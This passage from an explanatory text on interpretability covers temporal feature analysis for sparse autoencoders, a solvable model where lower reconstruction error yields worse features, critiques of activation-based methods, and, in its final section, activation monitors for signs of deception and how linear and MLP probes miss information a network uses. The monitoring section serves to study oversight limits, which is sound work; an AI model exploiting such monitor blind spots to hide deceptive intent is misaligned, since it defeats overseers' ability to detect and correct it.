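All the methods so far treat each activation in isolation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that this conflicts with how language works. An SAE's training objective sums a separate error and sparsity penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are statistically independent of those at the next, and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution throughout a text.

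Their measurements on two language models contradict both assumptions. The activations occupied more dimensions later in a text. The directions spanned by the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens captured as much as 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation.

Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of what they contain. This is the predictable part, which may use many atoms at once.
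2. The method subtracts the predictable part from the activation.
3. An ordinary SAE encoder describes what is left, the novel part, with a few atoms.
4. Training minimises the error of the two parts together and penalises only the novel part for using many atoms.

The first step isn't a true forecast, because the attention layer sees the current activation when it decides how to weight the past.

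On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73 per cent of the variance on stories, 79 per cent on web text and 75 per cent on code, almost exactly the same as the best ordinary SAE. But in 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event, while ordinary SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

The researchers also used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" looks like a noun but is a verb. The predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while the ordinary SAEs grouped them by the misleading one.

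Some of this follows from the design, since a method that averages over earlier tokens tends to produce a part that changes slowly, and events in a story also change slowly. Editing the model's activations gives better evidence of whether the model uses the predictable part. In one such experiment, the researchers gave the model a random walk through a small network of words, so that only the context determined which words were neighbours. The predictable part recovered the layout of the network. When the researchers replaced the final token's position in this layout with that of another word, the model's predictions shifted to the other word's neighbours.

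Recurrent networks seem a natural application, because each hidden state is built from the last. In the toy code, the states after each token of b, a, b are

$$b, \qquad b + 0.4a, \qquad 1.16b + 0.4a$$

Subtracting each state from the next gives 0.4a and then 0.16b, so the differences reveal the repeated b without knowing the scales. Temporal feature analysis could find this solution if its attention layer put all its weight on the previous state. But it might not find it, because it also assumes that the two parts are perpendicular, and 0.16b is not perpendicular to b + 0.4a.

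In a GRU, the change between steps is $z_t \odot (u_t - h_{t-1})$, which mixes the new content with the loss of old content, so subtracting consecutive states would isolate the new content less cleanly. Subtraction also requires the intermediate states, while the network's decoder has only the final one. Success with this method would therefore show what the network stored and when, but not how it recovers the sequence from the final state.

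### Lower error, worse features

Researchers often compare these methods by reconstruction error. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analyse a case where this leads to the wrong choice. PCA stands for principal component analysis. Leaving aside a rescaling step, their data have the form

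$$x = \lambda u + \nu v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are hidden directions and the numbers $\lambda$ and $\nu$ vary from sample to sample. In their main example, $\lambda$ follows a bell curve around zero, and $\nu$ is $-\sqrt{2}$ when $\lambda$ is within about 0.67 of zero and $+\sqrt{2}$ otherwise.

The value of $\lambda$ determines $\nu$, yet their correlation is zero because positive and negative values of $\lambda$ cancel. The rescaling makes the variance along $v$ the same as that of the noise. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it finds $u$ but cannot distinguish $v$ from the noise. The dependence appears in the average of $\lambda^2\nu$, which is about 1.2 instead of zero.

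The researchers trained the smallest possible autoencoder, which has one unit and reconstructs $x$ as $w\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$, up to scaling. As with SAEs, what it finds depends on the nonlinearity. If $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, training finds the same direction as PCA. With a ReLU and enough data, $w$ overlaps with both $u$ and $v$. With tanh, the autoencoder misses $v$ in this example because the function's symmetry cancels the effect of $\lambda^2\nu$, but it can find $v$ for some other kinds of dependence.

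The linear autoencoder always has a lower reconstruction error than the ReLU autoencoder, since no other reconstruction along a single direction has a lower squared error. But when the learned direction was used to predict the sign of $v \cdot x$, the linear autoencoder did no better than guessing, while the ReLU autoencoder made substantially fewer mistakes. When data were plentiful, ReLU also did better on this task than ELU, another nonlinear function, even though ReLU had the higher reconstruction error.

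In this model $v$ is an ordinary direction, and a linear probe trained on enough labelled examples could find it. The nonlinearity helps to discover the feature without labels, but isn't needed to read it afterwards. The proof shows that lower reconstruction error alone is not enough reason to prefer one method's features over another's. It covers only one-unit autoencoders and one family of data, so it doesn't show that reconstruction error generally misleads researchers who work with SAEs.

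### From activations to weights

Some interpretability researchers raise a broader objection that applies to any decomposition of activations. They argue that activations reflect the structure of the data as well as that of the model's computation, and that the activations of one layer aren't enough to distinguish the two.

For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number $x$ by adding two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The activation is (3, 0) for $x = 3$ and (0, 3) for $x = -3$. A linear probe can recover $x$ exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first, and an SAE would find two clear atoms, one for positive numbers and one for negative. The sign of $x$ is therefore linearly accessible, but the network doesn't use it, because the output depends only on the sum of the units and swapping their values doesn't change it.

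The output weights (1, 1) make that obvious in this network. A large network may compute thousands of functions with overlapping groups of neurons, and the few directions that later layers read would not stand out in the activations. Smith's coloured shapes raise the same problem, because the activations alone don't show whether later layers read colour and shape separately.

Defenders of activation methods reply that researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it and observing the output. This test would expose the unused sign in the example. Critics answer that the test uses information from outside the activations, which supports their point. The test may also fail to distinguish the model's feature from a nearby direction that has a similar effect.

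Another reply is that a decomposition can be useful even if it differs from the model's own. Someone who knows that an activation represents a red square has learned something, whether the model stores that as one feature or two. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as exploratory tools. But the critics point out that the raw neurons also describe an activation completely, so a useful decomposition has to do more than that. They doubt that SAEs reliably do, though they accept that their examples don't prove activation methods must fail.

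One response is to use more of the network. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers. Neither fully solves the problem, because if a layer only rotates a curve that the model never uses, the curve remains in the layer's output and both methods can find it.

A more radical approach decomposes the weights directly. The researcher tries to divide the weights into parts that each do a distinct job, by minimising some measure of how complicated the parts are. This reverses the usual order of finding features first and then working out how they interact. It avoids structure that exists only in the data, but requires a much larger search. For example, a GRU with 64 units has 64 numbers in its state but 12,288 in its three recurrent matrices alone.

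Even so, the small GRUs would be a good test, because a GRU uses the same weights at every step and researchers already know part of the answer. A successful decomposition should find the mechanism that closes the gates together in the 64-unit networks and at different times in the 1,024-unit ones. The result would still depend on the chosen measure of complexity, just as an SAE's result depends on its sparsity penalty. Researchers also can't tell from the weights alone what the inputs mean. The same weights could be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, so researchers would still need to run the network on real inputs to interpret the parts.

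### Monitors that find nothing

One proposed safety use of interpretability is to monitor a model's activations for signs of danger, such as an intention to deceive. A simple monitor takes the dot product of each activation with a direction and raises an alarm above a threshold. If the alarm stays off, the activation has only a small component along that direction, but the information could still be present.

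A linear probe could decode hardly any of the sequences that the 64-unit GRUs repeated correctly, so someone who relied on the probe would have concluded that the networks had forgotten almost everything. The example shows that a trained network can use information that a linear monitor misses. It doesn't show that language models hide dangerous information in this way, because the sequences were random tokens.

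A lack of alarms is less reassuring the more often the monitor misses the information it is meant to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of activations contain the information and the monitor never raises a false alarm. An activation that sets off no alarm then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing the information if the monitor misses 2 per cent of these cases, but still about a 9 per cent chance if it misses 90 per cent.

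Developers can estimate the miss rate only from cases where they know the information is present, and the estimate holds only if the model encodes that information the same way in the cases they care about. A monitor that works well on short texts might fail on long ones if the model encodes the information differently there. More flexible monitors reduce this risk but do not remove it, since an MLP probe did almost as badly as the linear probe on the 64-unit GRUs.
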